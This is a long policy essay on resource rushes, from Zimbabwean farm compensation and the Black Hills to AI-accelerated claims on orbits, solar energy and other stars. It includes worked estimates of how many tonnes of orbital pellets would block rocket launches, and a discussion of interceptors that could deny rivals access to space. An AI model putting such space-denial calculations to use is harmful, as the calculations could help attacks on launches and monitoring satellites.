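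In 2020 Zimbabwe's government agreed to pay former farmers $3.5 billion for buildings, irrigation and other improvements, but nothing for the land itself. It promised half within a year and the rest over the next five (DW, *Zimbabwe compensates white farmers with billions*, 2020). A year later the farmers had received $1 million from a state-linked mining company, and the government was asking for more time (Rukuni, *Zimbabwe starts paying white farmers*, 2021). In April 2025 it gave the first 378 farms $3.1 million in cash and promised the remaining $308 million in bonds at 2% interest (Taipei Times, 2025).

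By October 2026 the total had reached $508 million, of which $12.6 million was in cash, according to The Zimbabwean. That is about $3,150 in cash for each of the 4,000 farmers the agreement covers. The bonds are worth less than their face value. An investor who wanted a 10% annual return would pay only about half the face value for a ten-year bond paying 2%.

Foreign owners whose countries had investment treaties with Zimbabwe have recovered a larger share. By August, the government had paid $40 million of the $110.5 million due for 93 such farms, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026). The government also plans to return 67 European-owned farms as it seeks debt relief, according to The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe to Return 67 European-Owned Farms as Harare Pushes for Debt Relief* (2026). About 400 white farmers have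 returned to work through joint ventures with the black Zimbabweans who now hold the land.

### The Black Hills award

A treaty of 1868 reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux and required three-quarters of their adult men to sign any later cession. In 1874 an army expedition led by George Custer reported gold there. Soldiers at first turned some miners away, but in late 1875 President Ulysses Grant ordered the army to stop keeping them out. After war broke out in 1876, Congress cut off food supplies to the Sioux until they gave up the hills. Only about a tenth of the men signed, but Congress took the land in 1877.

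The Sioux could not sue until Congress gave them permission in 1920. They filed in 1923, lost in 1942 and got another hearing only after Congress intervened again. In *United States v Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken the land and owed just compensation. It upheld an award of $17.1 million, based on 1877 values, plus simple interest of 5% a year, which came to about $105 million. With compound interest, the total would have been about $2.6 billion.

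The tribes refused the money because accepting it would have ended their claim to the land. It has stayed in a government account, which had grown to more than $1 billion by 2011. The courts dismissed a separate lawsuit for the land itself because Congress had provided only for compensation.

Congress could still have returned some of the land. In the 1980s Senator Bill Bradley proposed giving back about 1.3 million acres of federal land in the Black Hills without taking any private property, but the bill failed against opposition from South Dakota's politicians. In 1970 Congress had returned 48,000 acres of national forest around Blue Lake to Taos Pueblo in New Mexico, a much smaller area with no comparable gold mines or tourist towns nearby.

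### Jurisdiction without land

In *McGirt v Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never abolished the Muscogee (Creek) reservation, which covers about three million acres and includes most of Tulsa. Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, of sex crimes on the reservation, and he argued that only the federal government could try him. State courts soon applied the Court's reasoning to other nations' reservations. Together, the reservations cover more than two-fifths of Oklahoma.

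Recognising a nation's jurisdiction gives it authority over some of the people and activities in an area, but doesn't transfer the property there. A family that owned a house in Tulsa before the McGirt ruling still owned it afterwards. The new authority was still substantial. Six years after the ruling, the Choctaw Nation's court caseload had grown by 1,000%, according to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026).

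Courts have since limited the ruling's effects. In *Oklahoma v Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Supreme Court let the state prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. In 2025 Oklahoma's supreme court let the state tax the income of a Muscogee citizen who lived and worked on the reservation. In October 2026 the Pawnee Nation lost a case over environmental regulation on tribal lands, according to *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma* (Wild, 2026).

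Other disputes remain open. A judge has allowed tribes to challenge state hunting and fishing licences on reservation land (Law360, *Okla. Tribes' Hunting Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says*). A federal appeals court scheduled arguments for 17 November 2026 on the status of the Osage reservation and on Muscogee authority over citizens of other tribes (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*).

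### Delay, cost and who ended up with the resource

| Case | Delay | Cost | Who has the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television channels | 8 years from the law to the end of the channel moves | $10.05 billion to sellers, about $1.9 billion for moves | Mobile companies |
| Lower C-band | 3 years from the order to clearance | $9.7 billion for speed, plus relocation | Mobile companies |
| Zimbabwean farms | 110 years from the first farms to the seizures | Violence, lost output and $3.5 billion in promised compensation | The state, with about 170,000 households farming the land |
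| Black Hills | 57 years from the lawsuit to the final ruling | $105 million award, still uncollected | The US government and private owners |
| Muscogee reservation | 113 years from Oklahoma's statehood to the ruling | Lawsuits and larger tribal and federal courts | Existing owners, with tribal, federal and state governments sharing authority |

The buybacks were quick largely because mobile companies valued the frequencies far more than the existing users did. Their bids were high enough to pay the old holders and leave money for the Treasury. Zimbabwe had no such buyer, since the aim was to give land to people who could not afford it. In a buyback, the resource also goes to the highest bidder, which does little for anyone excluded from the original rush.

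Zimbabwe's seizures put far more people on the land, but they destroyed much of the farms' output and left a debt that the country has barely begun to pay in cash. The American courts avoided that disruption by leaving the land with its current holders. But the Sioux wanted the hills, not the money, and after a century they still had not got them back.

In most of these cases, it would probably have been cheaper to act before the holders had built on their claims or sold them. An expiry date is meant to make this easier. But American broadcasting licences had expiry dates from 1927, and the government still ended up buying them back, so a time limit on a lunar site might be just as hard to enforce once someone had built a base there.

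## How rapid AI progress might set off new rushes

Most past rushes lasted years or decades, which gave governments time to change the rules, though many used that time badly. Rapid AI progress could start several rushes at once and leave governments much less time to respond.

### The intelligence and industrial explosions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of very fast AI progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe how such progress might set off new rushes for resources. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does much of the research needed to improve AI, so each generation of systems helps build a better one and progress speeds up.

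They estimate that the total research effort of AI systems was growing at least 25-fold a year in early 2025, compared with about 4% for human researchers. They calculate that if total research effort nearly doubled every year, a century of technological progress would fit into a decade. Even in their cautious scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort.

An industrial explosion could follow if robots also replaced human physical labor. Factories could then build robots and more factories without needing more workers, and output might double every few years or even every few months. Growth would start slowly because people would still have to build the first capable robots. None of this is certain, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that AI improving its own software would make progress accelerate.

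Rapid AI progress could encourage rushes by making claims cheap to file, making useless resources useful, making resources gain value faster, and moving faster than governments can negotiate treaties.

### When filing costs almost nothing

Many systems for allocating resources have relied on paperwork to limit the number of claims. Entrants in the FCC's mobile phone lotteries, for example, paid for engineering plans that AI could draft for far less.

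Making applications cheaper does not necessarily reduce the waste. In the earlier lottery for a prize worth 150, cutting the cost of each entry from 1 to 0.1 would raise the number of applicants from about 150 to about 1,500. Together they would still spend 150, but officials would have ten times as many forms to read. If people can reserve a resource by filing for it, a tenfold fall in the filing cost also makes it worth filing about 46 years earlier, assuming 5% interest.

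Something similar has already happened at arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers, usually before journal review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, says AI has called into question the "practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce independent papers. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests for staff and moderators, many of them volunteers.

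On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap. Rejected papers count towards the limit, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The report also says arXiv complained about "salami" papers, in which researchers split one piece of work into several submissions.

The cap resembles the rule of one homestead per person, and people can get around it in a similar way. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the cap applies only to the submitter, not to every author, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to how much time its moderators have, even though AI lets honest researchers work faster too.

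Posting a paper on arXiv does not stop anyone else from posting one, so the scarce resource is the moderators' time. That makes arXiv a good guide to what might happen at an agency that has to examine every filing, such as the ITU, but not to how hard people would compete for the orbits themselves. The ITU could use AI to read filings faster, but this would not create more room in the best orbits.

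Patents would be a more serious case, because each one lets its owner exclude others. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading company or country could file broad patents on an unprecedented scale. There is little evidence of this yet. *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that new patent families for generative AI grew more in 2024 and 2025 than in the preceding decade. But these are patents on AI technology, and people may have written all the applications.

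GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* puts the American patent backlog at 838,000 applications in January 2025. Many AI-written applications arriving at once would strain an office that was recently struggling to keep up, though the backlog doesn't show that AI caused the existing strain. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) reports that AI agents are starting to generate inventions faster than patent offices can define who owns them. If that continues, patent offices will have to decide who counts as the first inventor as well as who filed first.

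### New resources and earlier races

Sunlight in orbit is stronger and steadier than on the ground, but until recently few people thought of using it to run data centres. AI has raised the value of that energy by increasing the demand for computing. AI could also make the energy cheaper to use, through better robots and rockets.

A discussion published by Forethought suggests that orbital data centres could compete with those on the ground if launches cost about $100 a kilogram. Reaching that price depends on Starship, SpaceX's very large reusable rocket. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) assumes that the price is now around $1,000 a kilogram and falls 23% a year, so it would take almost nine years to reach $100. A sceptical reader of the discussion put the chance of reaching $100 by 2032 at less than 5%. SpaceX's request for a million satellites therefore came before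 anyone knew whether the resource would be worth using.

The open ocean could become valuable in the same way. People use energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If robots could build and maintain solar farms cheaply at sea, a country might cover large areas of the high seas with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that such a presence would be hard to challenge, even if its legal basis were doubtful.

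Faster growth in a resource's value also makes the race happen earlier. At 5% interest, raising the growth rate of a plot's income from 3% to 4.9% a year would make the race about 80 years too early instead of 30. But interest rates would probably rise during an industrial explosion. With 30% interest and 20% income growth, the race would be only five and a half years too early. The waste would still be serious, because the plot's income would triple in that time.

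A rush can also begin before the growth does. A company that expects an asteroid to become valuable in ten years has a reason to claim it now, provided a claim is cheap and others will respect it. People who expect an industrial explosion could therefore race for resources even if it never happens.

### Slow treaties

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem for governments by imagining the last century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

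If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, the five-year plan of the UN working group on space resources would span what would otherwise be 50 years of technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that advanced AI would shorten such negotiations very much. They expected major new agreements on outer space around 2027, but the UN principles due that year would not be binding.

### From a temporary lead to lasting dominance

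The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, and many materials that are scarce here are much more abundant in asteroids. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country or company that took these resources first could turn a temporary technological lead into a huge material advantage. It could then dominate its rivals without attacking them or even making them poorer.

Their historical example is Russia. They say that a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s used its better military technology to expand its territory 50-fold by 1900, and that modern Russia remains powerful largely because of the land it inherited.

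The 50-fold figure looks too high. By common estimates, Moscow ruled about 2.8 million square kilometres in the 1530s and the Russian Empire covered about 22 million in 1900, an eightfold increase. A 50-fold increase requires counting from the 1460s, before Moscow absorbed neighbouring Russian states that had similar weapons.

Russia's technological lead was also mainly over the peoples of Siberia, not over other great powers. China, a strong rival, forced it to withdraw from the Amur River under a treaty in 1689, and Russia did not regain the area until the 1850s. Its size also did not protect it from losing the Crimean War to Britain, France and their allies in 1856. The example shows that a state can keep territory long after losing the advantage that won it, but it is weak evidence that territory leads to dominance over equals.

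Space resources might give their owner more power than Siberia gave Russia. Much of Siberia's oil and gas stayed in the ground for centuries after Russia took the land, whereas robots could turn an asteroid into more robots within months or years. A leader could then use each claim to make the next one. But this advantage comes from the industrial explosion, so Russia's experience is not evidence for or against it.

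### Collecting the Sun's energy

The largest prize in the solar system is the Sun's energy. A Dyson swarm, a vast group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would capture it. One space-governance researcher has modelled a race to build such a swarm, starting from a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Machines would mine asteroids, turn the material into thin collectors and use the collectors' power to mine more.

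Growth of this kind looks slow until near the end. In the 2013 design, which takes apart Mercury, mining lasts 31 years, but 99% of the material comes in the last four. In the researcher's model, a company's collecting area grows 80-fold in the first four years after the process gets going, and 150-fold in five. If the company began with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match it.

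A large government could afford $40 billion, about half what bidders paid for American C-band licences. The harder part may be building and launching so many collectors at once. The rival could also choose to stay behind. If both sides then doubled their collectors at the same rate, a fivefold lead would remain fivefold. The late surge would make the gap in watts enormous, but to increase its share, the leader would have to grow faster than its rival or obstruct it.

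Rapid AI progress might set off a rush to place solar collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade those farther out. One researcher expects rivals to compete for ever closer orbits until the collectors overheat or become too expensive to cool.

The researcher puts the output of 0.1% of a full swarm at 700 million times the Earth's. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and people use about 2 × 10¹³, so a thousandth of the Sun's output is about 19 billion times human use, or about 4 billion times if the collectors turned a fifth of the light into electricity. It is also 2.2 million times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The researcher's figure matches none of these, but correcting it does not weaken the argument, since even a small part of a swarm would produce far more energy than everything on Earth.

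The dates are much less reliable. The researcher expects construction to start between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years. These estimates come largely from calculations the researcher has not published, partly out of worry that they would show people how easy a swarm might be to build. When a critic asked about the construction time, the researcher called it a subjective opinion. Much depends on the speed of copying. In another estimate, a billion-kilogram colony on Mercury that doubled in size every month could take the planet apart in about four years.

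Critics also doubt that one party would get such a head start. Anyone with machines that could build a swarm could also use them to expand industry on Earth, so rivals would already be growing as fast as they could, and none would willingly delay for a year. The researcher replies that a weaker country might put all its resources into space while a stronger one invested at home.

Growth on Earth could also settle the contest first. The Earth receives nearly 9,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use, which in principle leaves room for about 13 doublings of energy use. A country that pulled far enough ahead during this growth might stop its rivals from launching anything. The researcher partly accepts this, and guesses that there is about a 70% chance that the long-term outcome depends on events on Earth and a 30% chance that it depends on the race for the Sun.

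The scenario also includes a secret start, disguised as ordinary asteroid mining. The researcher gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then only briefly. That estimate may be too high, because the technology would first need a research programme larger than Apollo.

### Control of launches

A country could keep others away from space resources by controlling launches into space. Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, summarises a November 2026 discussion between Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there. They consider whether SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and whether the country could then "pull up the ladder".

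SpaceX launched more than 2,200 tons to orbit in 2025, over 80% of the world's total, according to the Washington Examiner's opinion piece *SpaceX has a monopoly* (2026). If everyone else continued to launch about 550 tons a year, SpaceX would need to launch about 54,000 tons a year to reach 99%, or roughly one Starship flight a day carrying 150 tons.

Even if the United States launched more than anyone else, it would need weapons or a credible threat to stop others from launching. Parrack and Davidson discuss the orbital interceptors planned for Golden Dome, an American missile-defence system. An interceptor that could hit a missile on its way up might also be able to hit a rocket heading for orbit.

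Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, damaging them with ground-based lasers, or striking launch sites. They might also act before the system was complete if they thought it would undermine their nuclear deterrent. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it, though rivals have little reason to rely on this because it depends on the choices of future presidents.

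The lead may not last either. CSET's *Key Takeaways Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* finds that China is able and willing to fund competitors to the leading American companies. But new rocket companies struggle to raise enough money to enter, and an early leader gets more chances to improve its designs. The leader could also start making things from material already in space instead of launching everything from Earth.

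The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares SpaceX with the East India Company, which Britain took two centuries to bring under control. Alessio Terzi and Stefano Marcuzzi, whose research it presents, argue that no American administration has much reason to curb SpaceX, because that would slow the country in its race with China. They want the government to write conditions on competition and data access into its contracts, keep other launch companies available and place public representatives on the boards of companies that run critical infrastructure. The comparison overstates SpaceX's independence, because SpaceX needs American licences to fly, whereas the East India Company had its own army.

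### Closing space with debris

Someone who had already reached space might instead try to block the way with debris. Forethought estimates the danger to a departing rocket with a simple formula:

P = 1 − e^(−nσvT)

P is the chance of a fatal collision, n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is their speed relative to the rocket, and T is the time the rocket spends among them. A rocket with an area of 100 square metres that takes 500 seconds to pass through low orbit today has about a one in two million chance of a fatal collision. A satellite's risk is much higher because it stays there for years.

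Satellite collisions could set off a chain reaction, known as Kessler syndrome, in which fragments from each collision cause more collisions. In one severe case, Forethought assumes the danger rises 500,000-fold. A rocket would still have a 78% chance of getting through, so each successful departure would take about 1.3 launches on average.

Deliberately releasing pellets about a millimetre wide would be more effective. Forethought's formula implies that 59,000 tonnes of pellets would cause an average of ten collisions per launch. The note gives only about 6,000 tonnes because of an error in converting kilograms to tons, which also makes its cost estimates about ten times too low. At $1,000 a kilogram, launching 59,000 tonnes would cost about $59 billion and take nearly 400 Starship flights.

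The table uses the corrected weights. The last column assumes shields that stop 99% of otherwise fatal impacts.

| Debris in low orbit | Expected fatal collisions per launch, unshielded | Chance of getting through, unshielded | Chance with shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 0.0000005 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Severe chain reaction | 0.25 | 78% | 99.8% |
| 59,000 tonnes of pellets | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 90% |
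| 590,000 tonnes of pellets | 100 | effectively zero | 37% |

Engineers already know how to build such shields. A thin outer sheet breaks a fast-moving pellet into smaller pieces, which spread the impact over a wider area of the wall behind. The International Space Station uses this method, though it orbits below the most crowded region. Heavy shields would reduce a rocket's payload, and nobody has tested them in debris as dense as this.

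An attacker would also have to keep replacing small particles, because they fall back into the atmosphere fairly quickly. Other countries would notice hundreds of launches and could strike the launch sites. Pellets thrown loose from the Moon would not settle into low orbit unless something slowed them down when they arrived. A spacecraft could carry and release them, but to slow down it would need fuel or months of repeated passes through the upper atmosphere, which would give others time to respond.

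Debris alone therefore probably cannot block access to space. But it could destroy many of the satellites that countries use to watch for missile launches and check compliance with arms-control agreements, which could make war more likely.

### The trade-off between waste and concentration

In the timing model, a claimant far ahead of its rivals can wait for the best date, so less of the resource's value is lost. If one country had 99% of launch capacity, it would have less reason to rush to the asteroids, but it could also keep nearly all the gains. Helping rivals catch up would spread power more widely, but it would make the race more wasteful unless the countries also agreed on how to divide the resources.

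Even a leader may rush if it thinks its lead is temporary. The 99% estimate could therefore encourage the United States to take resources before China catches up, and China to act before the gap grows. Agreeing on shares would help both, because neither would have to rush to avoid getting nothing.

### Early agreements or later advice

Some people would leave these questions to future AI systems, which might understand them better than anyone does now. If they prove wise and trustworthy, rules written today could look as poorly designed as 160-acre homesteads on dry grazing land.

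MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems but think it fails where the opportunity to act will close first. For example, neither the United States nor China now knows which of them will lead, so both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it will no longer have a reason to make that bargain.

Uncertainty makes agreement easier to reach but less urgent, as the poor response to the Moon Agreement suggests. A promise to share would also be hard to enforce against a country that had become much stronger than all the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could help countries make binding commitments, but nobody has shown that it can make a promise of that size binding.

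A temporary limit requires less of governments than a permanent division. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that take effect only after a clear trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. Countries could agree in advance that claims made after that point would remain provisional until they had decided how to divide the resources. That would let them draw on better advice later. The agreement would work only if countries could detect large mining operations early and stopped anyone from building so much that the provisional claims became impossible to reverse.

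## Races to launch self-replicating space probes

Governments could inspect an asteroid mine and order its operator to stop, so provisional claims might work inside the solar system. But they could not easily recall a spacecraft on its way to another star. If the spacecraft could copy itself on arrival, one launch could lead to claims on millions of stars.

### Land, mine, copy, relaunch

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself. It would follow stored instructions to build the new machine, then copy the instructions into it. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, would land on an asteroid or moon, mine it, build copies of itself and launch them towards other stars, where each would do the same.

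The engineer Robert Freitas published a detailed design for a self-replicating space probe in 1980. According to *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), the part that copied itself would weigh 500 tons, run on nuclear fusion and take 500 years to make a copy, largely because it would gather fuel slowly.

Even at that pace, travel would take longer than copying. If the number of probes doubled every 500 years, it would reach 100 billion, roughly one for each star in the Milky Way, after 37 doublings, or 18,500 years. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need a million years to cross it without stopping. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years to fill the galaxy. The longest is about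 3% of the galaxy's age.

The physicists Michael Hart and Frank Tipler used such figures to argue that another civilisation would have had ample time to reach Earth, so the lack of any sign of one means that humanity is alone (Williams, 2026, *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*).

### Sagan and Newman's objection

In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that a wise civilisation would never build such probes. A copying error might produce some that ignored the limits on their replication and turned everything they found, including their makers' home, into more probes. If every civilisation avoided building probes for this reason, their absence would be weak evidence that nobody else exists.

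Tipler had already answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can design checks that stop a faulty copy from working. Wiley adds that filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer.

This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a cancer kills one person, while one runaway probe could spread through the galaxy. Checks on copying also do nothing about a fault in the original design, which every copy would inherit.

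Sagan and Newman's argument also depends on everyone being cautious. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a civilisation contains many groups with different aims, and only one has to launch probes. A race would make caution harder, because a group that spent longer testing its probes would launch them later.

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand also objected that mutant probes might prey on the others and slow the expansion. Wiley replies that predators could not catch their prey between stars and would also have to stop to make copies, so the outermost probes would stay ahead.

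### What exists today

Spacecraft have collected samples from asteroids, and a device on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air. But nobody has built a machine that can make all its own parts from raw rock. Computer chips may be the hardest part, since a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars and depends on specialised suppliers around the world. Spacecraft are also far too slow. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at about 17 km a second, and at that speed a probe would take some 75,000 years to reach the nearest star.

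In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the engineer Alex Ellery calls self-replication a near-term capability and expects it before interstellar propulsion, which might be practical within half a century. He doubts that language models could run a probe, because they do not learn by sensing and moving through the physical world. That judgement may soon be outdated as AI improves, but a self-replicating probe would still need a chip factory.

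Armstrong and Sandberg are more cautious about dates. They expect self-replicating machines and the necessary AI within the next few millennia, but accept that automation might have a fundamental limit. They cite living things as evidence that self-replication is possible. An acorn weighing a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, though it needs soil, air and water to do so.

Elon Musk said in February 2026 that Tesla's Optimus robot would become the first von Neumann machine, according to *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (The News International, 2026). Robots that assembled other robots from delivered parts would fall far short of a von Neumann machine. In October, Musk said that Google's co-founder Larry Page might be right about such probes exploring the galaxy by 2100, according to Fraga's *Musk admite que Larry Page pode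 estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia* (2026). Exploration could only have begun by then, since even light leaving today would have travelled less than 75 light-years.

### A launch to every reachable galaxy

*Eternity in six hours* outlines how a civilisation could settle other galaxies using known physics and full automation. The civilisation would first build the Dyson swarm of solar collectors described earlier, using material from Mercury. Electromagnetic launchers would then fire probes directly at every galaxy the probes could reach. On arrival, each probe would build its own swarm and send copies of itself to the surrounding stars, so two or three generations of probes could settle nearly everything within reach.

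Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the part that copies itself, the replicator, weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. The AI and blueprints would add little weight, because a gram of DNA can hold about 10²¹ bits, nearly half of all the data in the world by one estimate from the time. The rest of the probe is there mainly to stop it. For a rocket, the required mass follows from

Δv = c × tanh[(I/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

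Here Δv is the speed the probe must lose, c is the speed of light, m₀ is the probe's mass before braking and m₁ its mass afterwards. I measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel. I/c is about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. To stop from half the speed of light, a fission-powered probe must begin braking with about a million times the mass of its replicator. To stop from 99% of the speed of light, it would have to begin with more mass than Jupiter.

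The table gives the paper's four designs. The last two columns show how long the whole swarm would have to power the launches.

| Braking method | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tons | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tons | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
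| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Even a few hundred or thousand years is short compared with the journey, so the plan does not require a tiny replicator. It is much more sensitive to dust and fuel efficiency, which Armstrong and Sandberg identify as its weakest points. If the value of I for the fission rocket were 10% lower, the probe would have to be almost five times heavier.

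At 99% of light speed, hitting a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would be like a grenade blast and could destroy the probe. The paper's formula requires sending about 31 probes to each galaxy for one to survive the longest trip, and the paper rounds this up to 40. The number grows exponentially with dust density, so ten times as much dust would raise it from 31 to about 700 trillion. Dust is thicker inside galaxies, so probes might first need to travel more slowly to a launch site outside the Milky Way.

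Another difficulty is that each 5 kg probe would need more than 2 kg of antimatter, and physicists have made far less than a millionth of a gram in total.

### The energy calculation

A minute of the Sun's output would be enough to accelerate ten billion 1 kg probes to 99% of light speed if none of it went to waste. The energy of a moving probe is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Accelerating each probe to 99% of light speed, where the Lorentz factor γ is 7.09, takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. Armstrong and Sandberg's table lists ten times as much, but their totals match the lower figure. Ten billion probes need 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules, which the Sun emits in about 14 seconds.

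Energy losses lengthen the job to 86 seconds if the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into usable energy and the launchers waste half of that, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume. These probes carry no braking rockets and rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them on the way to very distant galaxies. They would fly past any nearby star unless they had another way to brake, such as a magnetic sail. With antimatter rockets, ten billion launches would take more than eight minutes.

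These times are short only because the Sun is so powerful. At humanity's present rate of energy use, launching one 1 kg probe would take nearly eight hours, and launching ten billion would take almost nine million years. The race to other stars therefore depends heavily on who controls industry in the solar system.

### Who would want to be first

Ordinary investors would have little reason to race. At 5% interest, a dollar due in 1,000 years is worth less than a billionth of a billionth of a cent today. The race would attract people who cared about the distant future for its own sake, or feared what rivals might do with it.

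Armstrong and Sandberg suggest several such groups. Some would want to spread their values or religion. Others would want to escape a government they disliked, and the government might send "police probes" ahead to stop them. A civilisation with no use for other galaxies could still claim them to keep them from someone else. Launches that need few resources make this more dangerous, because each group can easily protect itself from the others by going first.

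Racers would also spend more on speed. This table shows what that buys on a trip of 1,000 light-years:

| Share of light speed | Travel time (years) | Energy per kg (10¹⁷ joules) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 1,250 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 1,010 | 5.5 |
| 99.9% | 1,001 | 19 |

Launching a probe at 99.9% of the speed of light instead of 99% takes three and a half times as much energy and shortens a trip of about 1,000 light-years by only nine years. That would be a poor use of energy for someone with no rivals, but if the first to arrive gets the whole star, nine years could decide who owns it.

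The economist Robin Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" explains how this could shape an expansion. Suppose settlers move from star to star in jumps of ten light-years. Some use each star's resources carefully and take 200 years per jump. Others burn most of what they find to build and launch faster, and take 150. After 30,000 years, the hasty settlers have gone 2,000 light-years and the careful ones only 1,500. Because the hasty settlers reach new stars first, their descendants come to dominate the frontier, even if most people at the start preferred the careful approach.

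Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this model needs many short jumps. If probes fly straight from home to their targets, the hastiest probes have only two or three generations in which to gain on the others. This argument deals well with selection along the way, but rivals at home could still waste energy trying to beat each other to the same galaxies. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) says it is unclear how much they could waste, since nobody knows how much of a star's energy people could quickly turn into faster or more numerous probes.

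### The case for waiting

A probe launched early may not arrive first. If one leaves for a star 1,000 light-years away at half the speed of light, a probe traveling at 99% of light speed could leave 989 years later and still get there sooner. Launching early could therefore waste money while probe speeds are improving quickly.

This argument weakens as probes approach the speed of light. On a trip of about 1,000 light-years, nothing launched more than about ten years later can overtake a probe travelling at 99% of light speed. Over 100,000 light-years, the limit rises to about 1,000 years, so a late starter has a better chance of catching up on the way to a distant target than to a near one.

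Delaying a launch reduces the number of galaxies a probe can reach, because the universe's expansion carries them away. A probe traveling at 99% of light speed can reach galaxies up to about 13 billion light-years away, according to Armstrong and Sandberg's figures. If that distance shrinks by at most one light-year a year, each year of delay loses at most about one of the 4.1 billion reachable galaxies.

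Ellery cites an estimate that every second of delay in settling our group of galaxies loses about 10¹⁴ potential human lives. But stars like the Sun shine for about ten billion years, so a century of waiting uses up only about one part in 100 million of that time. Waiting a century would be worth that loss to someone who counted future lives equally if it made a badly designed expansion even slightly less likely. But a group that waits alone may lose everything to one that doesn't wait.

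### Whether the first arrival could hold a star

Defence dominance means holding a place takes far fewer resources than capturing it. If this is true between stars, whoever settles a star system first could keep it permanently. The settler would have a star's energy and planets of material, while an attacker would have to send everything across light-years and slow it down on arrival. The settler could also scatter dust in the attacker's path.

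Forethought assumes that defenders would have the advantage over attackers when it describes how each star might govern itself in peace, but this is uncertain. An attacker who only wanted to destroy a settlement would not have to slow its projectiles down. At 99% of light speed, 1 kg strikes with the energy of about 130 million tons of TNT. People 1,000 light-years away could see the launch about ten years before impact, and people four light-years away only two weeks before. A settlement spread across a planetary system would survive much better than one on a single planet, but an attacker might control thousands of stars.

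The first arrival, a 30-gram replicator, could hardly defend a planet just after landing. A swarm does most of its growing in its last few years, so a rival that arrived a year or two later might still win. Even if defenders had the advantage, the first arrival would need time to build before its claim was secure.

### A temporary ban on departures

The Outer Space Treaty's non-appropriation rule bars countries from claiming other stars but not from sending probes to them. Countries could agree to ban such launches temporarily. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists delaying decisions about space governance as one way to keep options open.

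A temporary ban might be easier to agree on than a permanent one. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes that major new institutions should need explicit renewal, and gives the example of Intelsat, a satellite organisation that began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later and took another four years. According to the essay, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

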